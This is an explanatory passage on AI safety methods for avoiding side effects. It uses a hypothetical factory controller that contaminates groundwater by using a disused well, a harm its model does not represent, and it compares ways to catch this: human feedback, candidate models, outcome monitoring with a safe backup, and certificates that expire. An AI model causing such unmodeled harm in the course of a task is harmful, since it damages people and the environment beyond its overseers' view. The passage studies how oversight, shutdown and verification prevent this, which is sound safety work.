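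This works if the human knows where the well leads. Nayebi proves that his assistant is beneficial on average if people switch it off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and if immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. He also shows that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. In his example, every action is harmful and the overseer approves all of them, so a fully corrigible assistant does harm every time.

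### Bringing in outside information

Other methods for avoiding side effects can protect an omitted variable only if they use information that the model lacks. The table shows whether each method does so for the groundwater.

| Method | Could it reveal the harm to the groundwater? |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | No |
| Rewards for possible future tasks | No |
| Asking people | Yes, if they know where the waste goes |
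| Reading preferences from the initial state | Only through a trace that the model records |
| Enlarging the model | Yes, once the model links the well to the water |
| Monitoring real outcomes | Yes, but usually after some damage |

A future-task reward is higher when the agent remains able to do tasks that people might give it later. If those tasks depend only on modeled states, this method misses the same harms as AUP and relative reachability. *Be Considerate* adds information about how much others value each state, but that information can't reflect a difference that the states don't represent.

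Asking people helps most when they judge actions. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 quiet days. She gives a 1 to the 80 days when a contractor collected the waste and a 0 to the 20 days when the controller used the well. A learned reward that depends only on noise would assign 0.8 to every quiet day, so the controller couldn't learn from it what to avoid. If the reward can also depend on the action, it can assign 0 to using the well, and the controller can avoid the well without ever representing groundwater. However, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't identify a person's reward function uniquely, even in unlimited quantities.

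If the model records a padlock on the disused well, a controller that infers preferences from the initial state might conclude that somebody didn't want the well used. The padlock wouldn't show why, and without one the controller would have no sign that the well should be left alone.

Designers can't add a missing variable to the model until someone or something proposes it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to use many candidate models instead of one. Suppose that only one of 20 equally likely candidates includes groundwater, and that using the well changes attainable utility by 40 out of 250 in that model and by nothing in the others. The average change is 2, so using the well would pass if the limit were an average of 5. It would fail if the limit of 5 had to hold in every candidate. But under that stricter rule, a single mistaken candidate can block an option, so a model that wrongly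 linked the treatment machine to dying fish could rule out the safe option too.

Learned models could supply candidates that the designers hadn't thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a test of whether a learning system gives enough probability to models that human experts have already written. A system that gave almost no probability to a standard model of groundwater would fail this test before anyone used the system to certify the factory.

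Monitoring can reveal errors that every candidate shares. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a trustworthy backup system when they disagree. The factory's noise and output would match the predictions every day, so this check would miss the contamination unless it eventually disrupted production. An independent measurement of the water could reveal the harm sooner. Overman and Bayati replace random goals with chosen evaluators and tune the penalty weight from observed losses, so real outcomes directly affect the penalty.

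Designers can also limit how long a certificate lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a system runs for a fixed period and then has to pass verification again or shut down safely. If the factory's certificate lasted a month, its owners could test the groundwater before renewing it. A bad result would give them a reason to add groundwater to the model, so that the next certificate could cover it.
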